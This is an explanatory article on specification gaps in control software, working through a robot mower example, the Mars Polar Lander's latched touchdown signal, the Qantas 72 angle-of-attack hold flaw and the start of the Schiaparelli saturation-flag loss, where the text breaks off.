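# Specification gaps in control logic: how timing and context change what a signal means

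## Signals, specifications and what it means for a part to be correct

Control logic is the set of rules by which a machine turns sensor readings into commands, such as to brake, open a valve or shut down an engine. Engineers write these rules into a specification, and testers check each part against it. A specification gap is a timing, a situation or a combination of signals that can occur in use but for which the specification gives no behaviour or the wrong one. A machine with such a gap can behave dangerously even when every part works as its designers intended. The standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its software shut off the descent engines too early because the unfolding legs had produced the same signal as a touchdown.

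In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) calls losses of this kind component interaction accidents and contrasts them with accidents in which something breaks.

### The control loop

A control loop consists of a process, a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures a property of the process, such as the temperature of a room or the speed of a wheel. The controller, which may be a program, a device or a person, receives the measurement and chooses a command. The actuator, such as a motor, a valve or a heating element, carries out the command. This changes the process, the sensor measures the change, and the loop repeats. In a control loop, a signal is any value or message that one part produces and another reads as information about the world or as a command.

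A controller uses sensor readings to update its process model, which represents the current state of the thing it controls, and bases its commands on that model. The model is a set of stored values in a program and a mental picture in a person. Leveson's simplest case is a thermostat, whose process model holds little more than the current temperature and the temperature the owner has set. If the stored reading is lower than the setting, the thermostat turns the heater on. New readings update the stored value, and the heater goes off when the two match. Because the thermostat compares only these two numbers, the heater will stay off in a cold room if the sensor is mounted beside a sunny window, even though the sensor, logic and heater all work.

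People are controllers too. In 1987, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* assumed the loading doors were closed and ordered the ship to sea with them open, and it capsized off Zeebrugge. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), point out that a process model can go wrong in several ways. A broken sensor can give it false readings, but the model can also stop matching the process when nothing is broken, because the design omits a measurement the controller needs or delivers it late.

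A signal therefore has no meaning of its own. An open switch is just a change in a circuit, and the designer assumes it means "someone has picked the machine up". That assumption may hold in one context and not in another. Context here means the state of the machine and its surroundings when the controller reads the signal.

### Requirement, specification and assumption

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, developed a way to keep track of such beliefs, most fully in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave says the paper explains exactly what requirements, specifications and knowledge of the surroundings are, and how they relate. A requirement (R) states what must be true in the world. A specification (S) states what a part must do, in terms of the signals it can read and send. An environment assumption (W) is a fact about the world that must hold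 for meeting S to bring about R. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page drawn from the paper, separates them by grammatical mood: assumptions describe the surroundings as they are with or without the machine, while requirements and specifications express wishes.

The three fit together in one line:

W, S ⊢ R

If W is true and the machine does S, then R follows. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* adds the condition that the statements in W and S must be consistent with one another. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so inconsistent assumptions could be used to "prove" that any machine is safe.

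*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo to show why R can't be put straight into the controller. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and it wants everyone who has paid to be able to enter. The computer in charge can sense a coin in the slot and a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It cannot sense that a visitor has entered, so a statement about entering is useless to it as an instruction. For Jackson and Zave, a specification must meet three conditions: everything it mentions occurs at the interface between machine and world, the machine controls whatever the specification constrains, and the machine can decide what to do from past events and states alone.

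Jackson and Zave treat the push on the turnstile's barrier and the arrival of its signal at the computer as a single instantaneous event. They judge it reasonable to ignore the delay in the wire for a turnstile. Where the delay does matter, the wire becomes part of the environment, and the push and the signal's arrival become two separate events. Jackson and Zave make this choice explicitly, but a designer who makes it without noticing adds an assumption about time that appears nowhere in W.

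In this scheme, calling a part "correct" means only that it meets the specification, S. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides the question of whether a system serves its purpose into four, the first of which is whether the program meets the specification. The other three are whether the specification secures the requirements if the assumptions hold, whether the developers found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found all the relevant facts about the world.

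### A robot mower

Take a robot lawnmower with front wheels on sprung arms. While the mower stands on the grass, its weight holds the arms up and keeps a switch closed. When the weight comes off, the wheels drop and the switch opens. The designers write:

- R: when someone lifts the mower, the blades stop.
- S: when the wheel-drop switch opens, the controller cuts power to the blade motor.
- W: lifting the mower always opens the switch at once.

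When someone lifts the mower, the switch opens at once (by W), the controller cuts the power (by S), and the blades stop. The last step also assumes that blades stop quickly without power. A heavy blade coasts, so a careful engineer would write down that assumption too.

Now the owner tips the mower up by its rear edge to scrape out wet grass. The front wheels still carry weight, so the switch stays closed and the blades keep turning a few centimetres from the owner's hand. Every part meets its specification and would pass a bench test. The switch is closed because the wheels bear weight, the controller cuts power only when the switch opens, and the motor turns because it has power. But W no longer holds, so S no longer guarantees R.

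A car handbrake in van Lamsweerde's paper has the same defect. No computer can sense that a driver wants to set off, so the controller uses motor speed as a sign of it. Motor speed rises when the driver presses the accelerator, and the controller then releases the brake. The logic is valid, but motor speed also rises when the air conditioning starts, which is very likely on a hot day, and the brake then releases even though the driver doesn't intend to move. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) sets out the 1993 Lufthansa landing accident at Warsaw in the same form, with two assumptions about wheels.

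### Three forms of gap

In a timing gap, a signal comes earlier, later, faster or in a different order than the specification allows for. Mud on the mower's wheel arms can slow their drop by a second, which makes "at once" false even for a straight lift. Leveson reports that an F-18 fighter was lost after a mechanical failure made inputs arrive faster than expected and overwhelmed the software. *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) reprints a later version of Jackson's turnstile in which entry costs two coins. A developer would expect a repeating sequence of two coins and then one visitor, and might build the machine to enforce it, but impatient visitors near closing time may not act in that order.

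In a context gap, the signal arrives on time but means something other than what the specification assumes. The tipped mower and the air-conditioned car are examples. Leveson and Thomas describe another, in which a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. On a ferry, every parked car moves with its engine off. The rental cars would not start on arrival, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks came to pull them ashore.

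The remaining form is a conflict between functions that each meet their own specification but together produce the wrong behavior. Suppose the mower also has a jam-recovery function, which restores power to the blades whenever they stop in the middle of a job. When someone lifts the mower, the switch opens, the lift function cuts the power, the blades stop, and the recovery function starts them again. W is entirely true in this case, but the specification lacks a rule for which function prevails. Leveson gives a harder example from automated trains. The doors must not open unless the train has stopped and lined up with a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency evacuation. Both rules protect passengers. If nobody specifies which one prevails when a train is burning in a tunnel, the outcome will depend on how the programmers happened to arrange the code.

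Leveson traces nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the twenty years before her book to flawed requirements, and hardly any to coding errors. She uses "requirements" broadly enough to include what S and W cover here. The figures she cites come from Robyn Lutz, who examined 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors arose most often from mismatches between the documented requirements and the ones the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. The study covers only two spacecraft, and errors caught in testing rather than accidents, so it supports the direction of Leveson's claim better than it supports "nearly all".

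### Why reliable parts do not make a safe machine

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behaviour over time and under given conditions. A failure is a departure from that behaviour. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. Reliability therefore depends on the specification S, while safety depends on what happens in the world, and a machine can have either one without the other. A chemical plant may make its product without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. A mower whose blades cut out at every bump would be unreliable, but its blades would be quite safe. Making something more reliable can even make it less safe. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and so does more damage.

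The usual way to raise reliability is to install copies. For example, the mower could have three front-wheel switches, with the controller cutting the power when at least two of them open. If each switch sticks closed in one lift out of a thousand, independently of the others, the chance that two or more stick is 3p² − 2p³ with p = 0.001, or about three in a million. This makes a failure from sticking switches more than three hundred times less likely than with a single switch. The extra switches don't help when the owner tips the mower by its rear edge, because the front wheels still carry weight and all three switches stay closed. Similarly, running the same program on the same input on three computers doesn't protect against an error in that program. For this reason, Leveson lists replication among the protections that worked well for electromechanical machines but do little against accidents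 that arise from software.

A tilt sensor would help because it replaces the false assumption with a weaker one, that every lift either drops the front wheels or tips the body. Adding the sensor changes both S and W, and someone has to think of it first. It also raises the question of what the mower should do on a steep lawn.

A backup can also fail to help because the controller has wrong information about the parts. Leveson describes an Air Force system with a relief valve against overpressure and a second valve as backup. The operator commanded the main valve to open, and the indicator lights showed it open, but it had stayed shut. The circuit behind the lights detected only that power had reached the valve, not that the valve had moved. The operator therefore saw no reason to use the backup, and the system exploded. The main valve did fail, so the misleading signal was not the only cause.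 But the designers had provided a backup for that failure, and a risk assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together. The assessment had left out the wiring, which made the operator's process model wrong when the backup was needed.

### The objection from hindsight

After any accident, someone can write a requirement that would have prevented it. If the absence of that requirement counts as a specification gap, then every accident involves one, and the term explains nothing. Hindsight adds to the problem. Leveson draws on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who notes that people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it was and how well others could have foreseen it. Ladkin and Sieker add a logical difficulty. To show that something cannot happen, engineers must show that they have considered every possible case. Ladkin and Sieker see this problem in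 both requirements and hazard analysis, and it means that no engineer can promise a specification without gaps.

The term "specification gap" stays useful if it is limited to accidents where someone could have stated the missing condition from what people knew beforehand. This excludes many boiler explosions in high-pressure steam engines, which were frequent in the first half of the nineteenth century. Leveson recounts that engineers then had little scientific understanding of how pressure built up in a boiler or what corrosion did to it. They didn't know enough physics to write down the condition that would have prevented the explosions, and calling that a specification gap would make the term too broad to be useful.

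The mower passes this test, because anyone who has owned one knows that people tip mowers up to clean them, and the condition can be found without waiting for an accident. van Lamsweerde describes a procedure for this called obstacle analysis. An analyst negates an assumption and looks for circumstances that would make the negation true, until they are specific enough for experts to judge how likely and how serious each one is. For the handbrake, the negated assumption is that motor speed rises while nobody presses the accelerator, and an engineer who knows cars can identify the air conditioning as a cause. For the mower, it is that someone lifts the machine and the switch stays closed. An analyst who spent a few minutes with a real mower would think of the rear edge, the mud, and probably a stuck spring.

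The test establishes only whether people could have stated a condition, not whether a team with hundreds of candidate conditions and a deadline would have picked it out. The investigator also knows the outcome. The best protection against hindsight is a document written before the event, such as a test report, a record of a similar incident, or a note from the team that built the sensor. Without one, "they could have known" is a judgement made after the event, and deserves the caution that Dekker's work recommends.

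## The Mars Polar Lander and the leg signal that looked like a landing

In June 1997, two and a half years before the Mars Polar Lander reached Mars, engineers tested how its landing legs unfolded and recorded a brief false signal from the sensors meant to detect the ground. After the spacecraft was lost, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, set up a review board. The board concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that such a signal had probably caused the software to shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

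The lander, built by Lockheed Martin Astronautics, arrived on 3 December 1999. It turned to enter the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth and cut off its signal as planned. Touchdown was due 12 minutes later and the first transmission from the surface 24 minutes after that, but no signal came. The lander sent no data during the descent because the project had decided to fund only what directly helped it land. The board therefore had no flight record of the descent and worked from requirements, code and ground tests.

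### Legs, sensors and engines

The lander was to unfold its three legs at about 1,500 metres, while still hanging from its parachute. It would then drop free and brake with twelve small engines. According to *Mars Polar Lander*, JPL's web page about the planned landing, the radar would switch off at about 40 metres. The lander would sink at a constant speed over the last 12 metres until sensors in its footpads detected the ground.

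The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust could overturn the lander. The lander might well come down at an angle, so contact by one leg was enough to trigger the shutdown. According to JPL, the software also had to protect against a premature signal or a failed sensor in any leg.

Each leg carried a magnet and a Hall effect sensor, which responds to magnetic fields. Pressure on the foot shifted the two relative to each other, weakening the field at the sensor, and below a certain level the sensor signalled touchdown. A leg that sprang out and rebounded at 1,500 metres could shift the same parts for a few hundredths of a second, even though nothing was broken. The environment assumption that a touchdown reading means a foot is on the ground was true at the surface but briefly false when the legs unfolded.

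### What the program did every ten milliseconds

The touchdown program used six variables:

- **Touchdown Monitor** recorded whether the program was running.
- **Current Touchdown Indicator** held the latest reading from a leg, True for touchdown and False for no touchdown.
- **Last Touchdown Indicator** held the reading from 10 ms earlier.
- **Indicator State** became True when a leg had given two touchdown readings in a row.
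- **Indicator Health** was Good or Failed.
- **Event Enabled** determined whether the program could stop the engines. It stayed Disabled until the radar measured 40 metres.

A start routine ran once, about twelve minutes before the lander was due at 40 metres. It set Indicator State to False, Indicator Health to Good and Event Enabled to Disabled. From then on, the program went through the same four steps for each leg, 100 times a second:

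1. Copy the current reading into the last reading.
2. Take a new current reading.
3. If both readings are True, set Indicator State to True. Otherwise leave it as it is.
4. If Indicator State is True, Indicator Health is Good and Event Enabled is Enabled, stop the engines.

Step 3 contains a persistence check, which filters out very short disturbances by accepting a signal only after it has been present for a set time or number of readings. But the step never sets Indicator State back to False, so the variable is also a latch, a stored value that stays set after the signal that set it has gone.

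At 40 metres, a second routine ran once to catch broken sensors. If the last and current readings were both True, it marked the sensor as Failed, since a lander at that height cannot be standing on anything. It then set Event Enabled to Enabled. For a leg whose false signal lasted long enough to give two readings, the variables changed as follows:

| Moment | Last and current readings | Indicator State | Indicator Health | Event Enabled |
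|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program starts | False, False | False | Good | Disabled |
| Leg unfolds at about 1,500 m | True, True | True | Good | Disabled |
| Leg comes to rest | False, False | True | Good | Disabled |
| Health check at 40 m | False, False | True | Good | Enabled |
| Next pass, at most 10 ms later | False, False | True | Good | Enabled: engines stop |

In JPL's timeline, the legs finish unfolding 4 minutes 13 seconds after entry, and the lander reaches 40 metres at 5 minutes 16 seconds. The latched value therefore lasted 63 seconds, while the program took about 6,300 more readings from that leg, nearly all of them "no touchdown". The sensor passed the health check because the check used the two latest readings, and by then the sensor was working correctly. The shutdown depended on Indicator State, which no step compared with those readings.

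The software for Lockheed Martin's next lander, planned for 2001, had one extra line between steps 2 and 3, which set Indicator State to False. With that line, the program recalculated the state on every pass from the two latest readings, so the false signal disappeared as soon as the leg came to rest. The program didn't need to store a touchdown signal between passes, because once the shutdown was enabled, two touchdown readings from a healthy sensor stopped the engines in the same pass. The latch could matter only for signals from above 40 metres, which the program should have ignored.

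Another possible repair would have been to make the health check read Indicator State and reject any leg that had latched. That would have kept the engines running at 40 metres, but if all three legs had latched, the lander would have had no sensor left to stop the engines on the ground.

The extra line does not protect against a false signal that arrives below 40 metres and lasts for two readings. The board noted that the sensor circuit had no electrical filtering and criticised the decision to allow a shutdown as soon as the radar switched off.

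### The chance of two readings in a row

Whether a false signal latched depended on how long it lasted and on when it began relative to the readings. Let T be the time between readings and d the length of the signal. The first reading after the signal begins comes after some delay u between 0 and T, and every value of u is equally likely if the leg's movement has no fixed relation to the program's clock. The second reading comes at u + T. Both fall within the signal if u + T is no greater than d, so the probability of two touchdown readings is:

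- 0 if d is less than T
- (d − T)/T if d is between T and 2T
- 1 if d is 2T or more

With T = 10 ms, a signal shorter than 10 ms never latches, and one of 20 ms or longer always does. A signal lasting d ms, where d is between 10 and 20, latches with probability (d − 10)/10.

In many tests with an engineering model and with the lander's own legs, the average length of the false signal ranged from 5 to 33 ms. The engineers suspected that the model no longer behaved like the flight legs because they had unfolded it so often. The flight legs would unfold for only the third time at Mars. So the engineers unfolded all three legs of the 2001 lander twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The last two columns below apply the formula to their measurements, first for the rule the lander used and then for a stricter rule of three readings.

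| Test | Leg position | False signal | Chance of latching, two readings | Chance of latching, three readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 12 ms | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 120° | 26.5 ms | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 240° | 7.3 ms | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0° | 16 ms | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 120° | 12 ms | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 240° | 25 ms | 1 | 0.5 |

One latched leg is enough to stop the engines, so either set of signals would have destroyed the lander. The board also counted the 16 ms signal in the second test as a trigger, although the formula gives it only a 0.6 chance of latching. This doesn't affect the outcome, because the 25 ms signal was certain to latch. But two tests are a small sample, and in each, only one leg was certain to latch. Without that leg, the chance of a shutdown would have been 0.2 in the first test and 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68 in the second, if the legs' timings are independent.

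Three consecutive readings span 20 ms, whereas two span 10 ms. If three are required, the probability that a signal lasting d ms will latch is zero below 20 ms, (d − 20)/10 between 20 and 30 ms, and 1 from 30 ms upwards. With the measured signals, this stricter rule would have reduced the chance of losing the lander from 100 per cent to 65 per cent in the first test and 50 per cent in the second.

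A stricter rule would delay engine shutdown at the real landing. The second reading comes between 10 and 20 ms after the foot touches the ground, and the third between 20 and 30 ms. Requiring three readings would leave at least 20 ms of the 50 ms limit for the command to reach the engines and the thrust to stop. But a signal of 33 ms, the longest average in the earlier tests, would pass a three-reading rule every time and a four-reading rule three times in ten. A five-reading rule would exclude it, but the fifth reading comes 40 to 50 ms after touchdown and could use up the whole limit. Counting readings therefore could not reliably distinguish an unfolding leg from a landing in the time available, so the program also needed to consider when the readings came.

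### The sentence that went missing

The project had written such a condition into a September 1996 change to the system requirements, which contained three requirements for detecting touchdown. The first required 100 readings a second, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere, but specified that use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface". The project later changed this height to 40 metres. The second requirement was a test of each sensor before use, and the third was two touchdown readings in a row from a single sensor.

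Engineers then transferred these requirements to the Software Requirements Specification, the document that defined what the programmers had to build. They left out only the sentence about the 12 metres, a condition short enough to write as a single logical formula. The resulting specification had four items. The software had to read the sensors 100 times a second and be able to check for touchdown whether or not the shutdown was enabled. When the shutdown was enabled, it had to mark any sensor already reporting touchdown as bad. Finally, it had to register a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from any good sensor, but no item limited how old those readings could be.

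The program started reading the sensors early because the project wanted the processor's workload to stay constant throughout the descent. Sudden changes in workload had caused problems on previous missions. The rule was sensible in itself, but it meant the program was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded. In hindsight, the board thought it would have been better to take no readings above 40 metres.

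In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson compares five accidents and finds that four involved software functions that were unnecessary or were running when they weren't needed. She counts the lander among these, but accepts that the early start may have seemed justified. The 2001 repair shows that the processor rule did not force the error, because the corrected program could still read the sensors from the beginning without keeping the result.

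The missing sentence might not have saved the lander. The board said only that leaving it out may have led the programmers to overlook the reset. The program already could not stop the engines above 40 metres, and a programmer who had read the sentence might have thought it required only that. The sentence gave a height without a reason and did not mention legs or false signals. Leveson suggests that the designers or a reviewer might have noticed the omission if they had known the reason for the requirement.

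The effect on testing is easier to establish. The unit tests, which exercise one piece of software at a time, were meant to verify the written software requirements. If the specification had included the sentence, testers would have had to check that the program ignored touchdown readings from above 40 metres. The board concluded that such a test could have caught the error.

### How the error survived the tests

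The leg test on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signal, but nobody recognised its importance. On 30 June, the software team held a walkthrough of the touchdown code, going through it together to look for mistakes. The engineer responsible for the Hall effect sensors was not there. The board thought he would probably have known about the signal and could have told the programmers.

The board could only guess why the test results did not reach more people. The mechanical engineers may not have passed them on in time. A systems engineer who did hear of them might have assumed that the 40-metre rule prevented the problem. The mechanical engineers may not have known how the software detected touchdown, so they would have had no reason to think a brief signal at 1,500 metres mattered. Each of these beliefs would have been reasonable for someone who knew only one part of the design. Staffing made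 such misunderstandings more likely, since many key technical areas each depended on one person and much of the development staff worked 60-hour weeks for long periods.

One software test gave false reassurance. Engineers simulated a sensor stuck permanently in the touchdown position. The program marked the sensor as bad, ignored it, and shut down the engines correctly when the other legs touched the ground. The health check was designed for this fault, but the engineers did not test a signal that came and went.

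The best opportunity to catch the software flaw came on 4 June 1998, when a team unfolded the legs on the spacecraft itself with the touchdown software running. The software registered nothing, even when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, because an error in a wiring drawing had led to incorrect sensor connections. The team corrected the wiring, pushed on the footpads again and got the expected signal, but did not repeat the unfolding. The board judged that a repeat might have exposed the software flaw. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) recommends that engineers rerun a test after correcting a deficiency in it unless they have a clear reason not to.

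Engineers had another chance to catch the flaw just before the landing. After NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, more than 50 JPL experts drew up a fault tree for the lander's descent, a diagram that traces a loss back to its possible causes. They included a premature touchdown signal, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns. That description did not match what the code did. The experts issued their final report on 1 December, two days before the lander arrived.

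Fault-tree analysis was more useful after the loss, when it led engineers to examine the code itself. They found an error in a different function, which was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if no commands arrived from Earth. After landing, this function did nothing until a command arrived, so it could not switch away from a receiver that had failed during the descent.

An engineer discovered the touchdown error by chance while testing the 2001 lander. He pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, noticed his mistake and let go. To his surprise, the program still shut down the engines prematurely. He had produced the one condition that the earlier tests had left out, a touchdown signal that ended before the shutdown was enabled.

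### Did the software do what was required?

Writers on safety often use the lander as an example of software that worked as specified. In *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, a set of teaching slides, Thomas writes that the software "responded as it was required to" and that no component failed. He also says the legs unfolded at 40 metres instead of 1,500. That oversimplifies the accident, because a signal at 40 metres could have stopped the engines without a latch, and the program's 63-second memory would not matter.

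Casani (2000), who chaired the review board, gave a different account in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. He said the software was supposed to ignore touchdown signals until the sensing logic was enabled, but was "not properly implemented".

The two descriptions conflict because they refer to different documents. The program met the four items of the software specification, at least as they were worded. It did not meet the system requirement, because at 40 metres it acted on readings taken at about 1,500 metres, and it failed to protect the lander against a premature signal. The specification gap arose when engineers moved the requirements from one document to the other.

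The 1997 leg test had already recorded the false signal, so it did not surprise everyone. Blackburn, Busser and colleagues (2001), who later applied an automated testing method to the lander's software, call the signal "unanticipated", which was true of the programmers. Because people could have stated the problem beforehand, this is one of the clearest specification gaps on record.

### How certain is the cause?

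The board wrote that there was "little doubt" about the probable cause, but without flight data it could not exclude others. It considered 33 ways the mission could have failed and judged seven plausible, including the engine shutdown. A micrometeoroid could have damaged the heat shield, shifting fuel could have made the lander lose control, or the lander could have come down on ground too steep or rough to survive. A second inquiry agreed on the most probable cause, in testimony SpaceNews published as *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*.

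The ground tests indicate that if the lander was still working properly when it reached 40 metres, its engines almost certainly stopped there. The tests provide no evidence about whether a damaged heat shield or a loss of control destroyed it earlier. They do make failures at the surface less likely, such as landing on steep ground or being covered by the parachute, because the engines would have had to keep running until the lander reached the ground.

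JPL gives two figures for the speed of impact, about 22 and about 20 metres per second. Both are for a lander falling at 13 metres per second from a height of 40 metres, under Martian gravity of about 3.7 metres per second squared. The impact speed would then be √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 21.5 metres per second, so 22 is the closer figure. The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second, and the lander would not have survived an impact at 20 or 22.

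NASA cancelled the 2001 lander in February 2000, but Spaceflight Now reports that its main systems later became the basis of a new spacecraft, Phoenix. A member of the Phoenix team told Computerworld, for *Back to Mars*, that the engineers had redone all the touchdown-sensor testing. Phoenix also shut off its engines when one of its three legs touched the ground, and it landed safely on 25 May 2008, according to JPL's *Phoenix Mars Lander*. The landing shows that a lander of this type could use leg sensors to stop its engines at the right time, though it cannot settle what happened to Mars Polar Lander.

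## How sampling, filtering and memory change what a signal means

The Mars Polar Lander's touchdown program had a persistence check, which ignored very short signals, and a latch, which kept a signal after it had ended. Control software uses several other methods like these to process sensor readings before making a decision. They make raw readings easier to act on, but each works only if events follow a certain timing, which specifications often omit. Such omissions contributed to injuries on an Airbus in 2008, the loss of a European Mars lander in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

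### From a reading to a decision

A program samples a sensor at fixed intervals, such as every 10 or 40 milliseconds, and uses each reading until the next one arrives. This assumes that nothing important happens between readings.

A persistence check works only if false signals are shorter than the check period and true ones are longer. True signals must also be steady, because a single contrary reading resets the count to zero.

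A program can also hold the last good value. When a reading looks wrong, the program instead uses the most recent reading that looked right, for a set time. This assumes that the measured quantity changes little during the hold and that the fault will be over when the hold ends. Designers usually remember the first assumption because it limits how long the hold can be, but the second is easier to forget.

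Hysteresis means switching on at one threshold and off at another, so the output doesn't switch rapidly back and forth when a reading hovers near a limit. A thermostat might start the heater at 19 °C and stop it at 21 °C. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the temperature crossed last. Suppose the robot mower has a tilt sensor that stops the blades at 30 degrees and lets them restart only below 20. The mower can cut a 25-degree bank all afternoon, but if a bump tips it to 31 degrees for a moment, it won't restart on the same bank. The designer assumed the tilt would soon drop below 20 degrees after any disturbance, which is true on a flat lawn.

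A timeout ends the wait when a signal is still missing or in dispute after a set time. Using one means assuming that only one explanation is left by then, although a late message looks the same as a lost one until it arrives.

Every sensor has a largest value it can measure. Beyond that value, many sensors report the maximum and raise a saturation flag to show that the true value may be higher. The controller's designers need to know how soon the flag clears once the true value is back in range, and they have to choose a number for the program to use until then.

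A reset erases stored values when an event occurs, such as a change of mode. A designer who adds one assumes that whatever happened before the event has no bearing on what follows. The Mars Polar Lander's program lacked a reset it needed, while the Uber car in Arizona had one that erased useful information.

### The cost of waiting

A longer persistence check rejects more false signals, but it also delays the response to true ones. Let F be the length of the longest false signal, D the time within which the machine must respond, and A the time the actuator needs. A check of length W rejects every false signal if W is greater than F, and the machine responds in time if W + A is no greater than D. Both are possible only if

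F + A < D

If this condition fails, no value of W will work, and the controller needs another kind of information, such as height for the Mars Polar Lander. The condition also leaves out the sampling interval, which makes the limits stricter in practice.

Requiring several readings in a row can give less protection against false signals than it seems to, because false readings usually share a cause, such as a bouncing leg or a faulty processor. If each reading has a 1 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others, the probability of three false readings in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. If a false reading instead has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one in 123.

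Requiring N detections in a row can also cause a delay of more than N readings. If a sensor detects a real event in only a proportion s of its readings, independently each time, the average number of readings needed is (1 − sᴺ)/((1 − s)sᴺ). Missed detections therefore slow long checks disproportionately. For s = 0.8, a rule of three takes 4.8 readings on average, and a rule of five takes 10.3.

### Qantas 72 and the reading after the hold

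On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers twice pushed the nose down. The first movement threw people against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces both movements to false readings of the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. An aircraft stalls if this angle becomes too large.

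Three units supplied the angle to the computers, which read it every 40 milliseconds. For most measurements, the computers used the middle one of the three values, so one bad unit could do little harm. They treated the angle of attack differently because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with these protections:

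1. If a sensor differed from the middle value by more than a set amount for over one second, the computers ignored its unit for the rest of the flight.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 differed by too much at any moment, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the hold ended, the computers used the current average of sensors 1 and 2 for one sample, without comparing it with the third sensor or limiting how far it could jump.

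A single short spike started a hold and was gone when the hold ended. A permanent fault lasted more than a second, so the computers rejected the unit before the hold ended. The remaining possibility was a short spike followed by another one that was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. Airbus reproduced the first nose-down movement in a simulation with these values:

| Time after first spike begins | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
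|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| First spike ends, before 1 s | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 1.6 s | about 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

An angle of 26 degrees would mean a stall, so two protective functions moved the elevators by a combined 10 degrees to lower the nose. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect. The faulty unit had begun sending spikes at 04:40:26 UTC. The first nose-down movement came at 04:42:27. The second came at 04:45:08, after a more complicated series of at least four spikes.

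The spare computers didn't help because all three ran the same rules on the same readings. After the first movement, the role of master passed from computer 1 to computer 3 and then to computer 2, which held it when the nose dropped again. A larger spike would have done less harm, because an average above 30 degrees would have switched off one of the two protective functions and left 6 degrees of elevator movement instead of 10.

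Airbus added the hold because an earlier version of the rules had rejected a correct left-hand sensor during a test flight in December 1991. Its engineers considered 1.2 seconds the longest time the aircraft could safely fly on an old angle during a manoeuvre. They therefore required the computers to accept a new value, unchecked, before a second hold could begin. This limited data age, the time between an event and the controller's response to it, but the accepted value might be false.

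The missing condition is that the first reading used after a hold must agree with the other sensors, however recently the last spike occurred.

Whether that was a serious risk depended on how often spikes came. Suppose a faulty unit gives false readings 1 per cent of the time, at random moments. Each hold then has a 1 per cent chance of ending on a false reading. The chance of at least one such ending is about 2 per cent over two holds, but 63 per cent over 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen very few on any one flight. The supplier's analysis of how the unit could fail didn't include repeated spikes either.

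In September 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft had already produced false stall warnings for about 30 minutes, with no effect on the flight path. Maintenance staff tested the unit, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service. Airbus told the ATSB that it did not know of any such event before the 2008 accident.

Engineers could still have found the condition without that history. The safety assessment had already listed a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, but it attributed this to two units failing together. According to the ATSB, engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically trying all types of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes. That would have been practical for a small change to one algorithm, though not for the whole flight control system. The flaw was less foreseeable than the Mars Polar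 Lander's, because no test report had recorded the dangerous pattern. But an engineer could have asked, from the rules alone, what would happen if a reading was false when the hold ended.

The flaw caused one accident in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification limit for a failure of this severity. Airbus nevertheless removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings oscillate.

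### Schiaparelli and the flag that stayed up

The European Space Agency's lander Schiaparelli reached Mars on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) describes the inquiry into its loss, which found that a rotation sensor had reached its maximum reading just after the parachute opened. The flag that reported this stayed set longer than the engineers expected.

The lander calculated its orientation by integration, multiplying each measured rotation rate by the time since the last reading and adding up the results. While the saturation flag was set, the software used the sensor's maximum rate. The engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds. According to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016), it lasted about one second.

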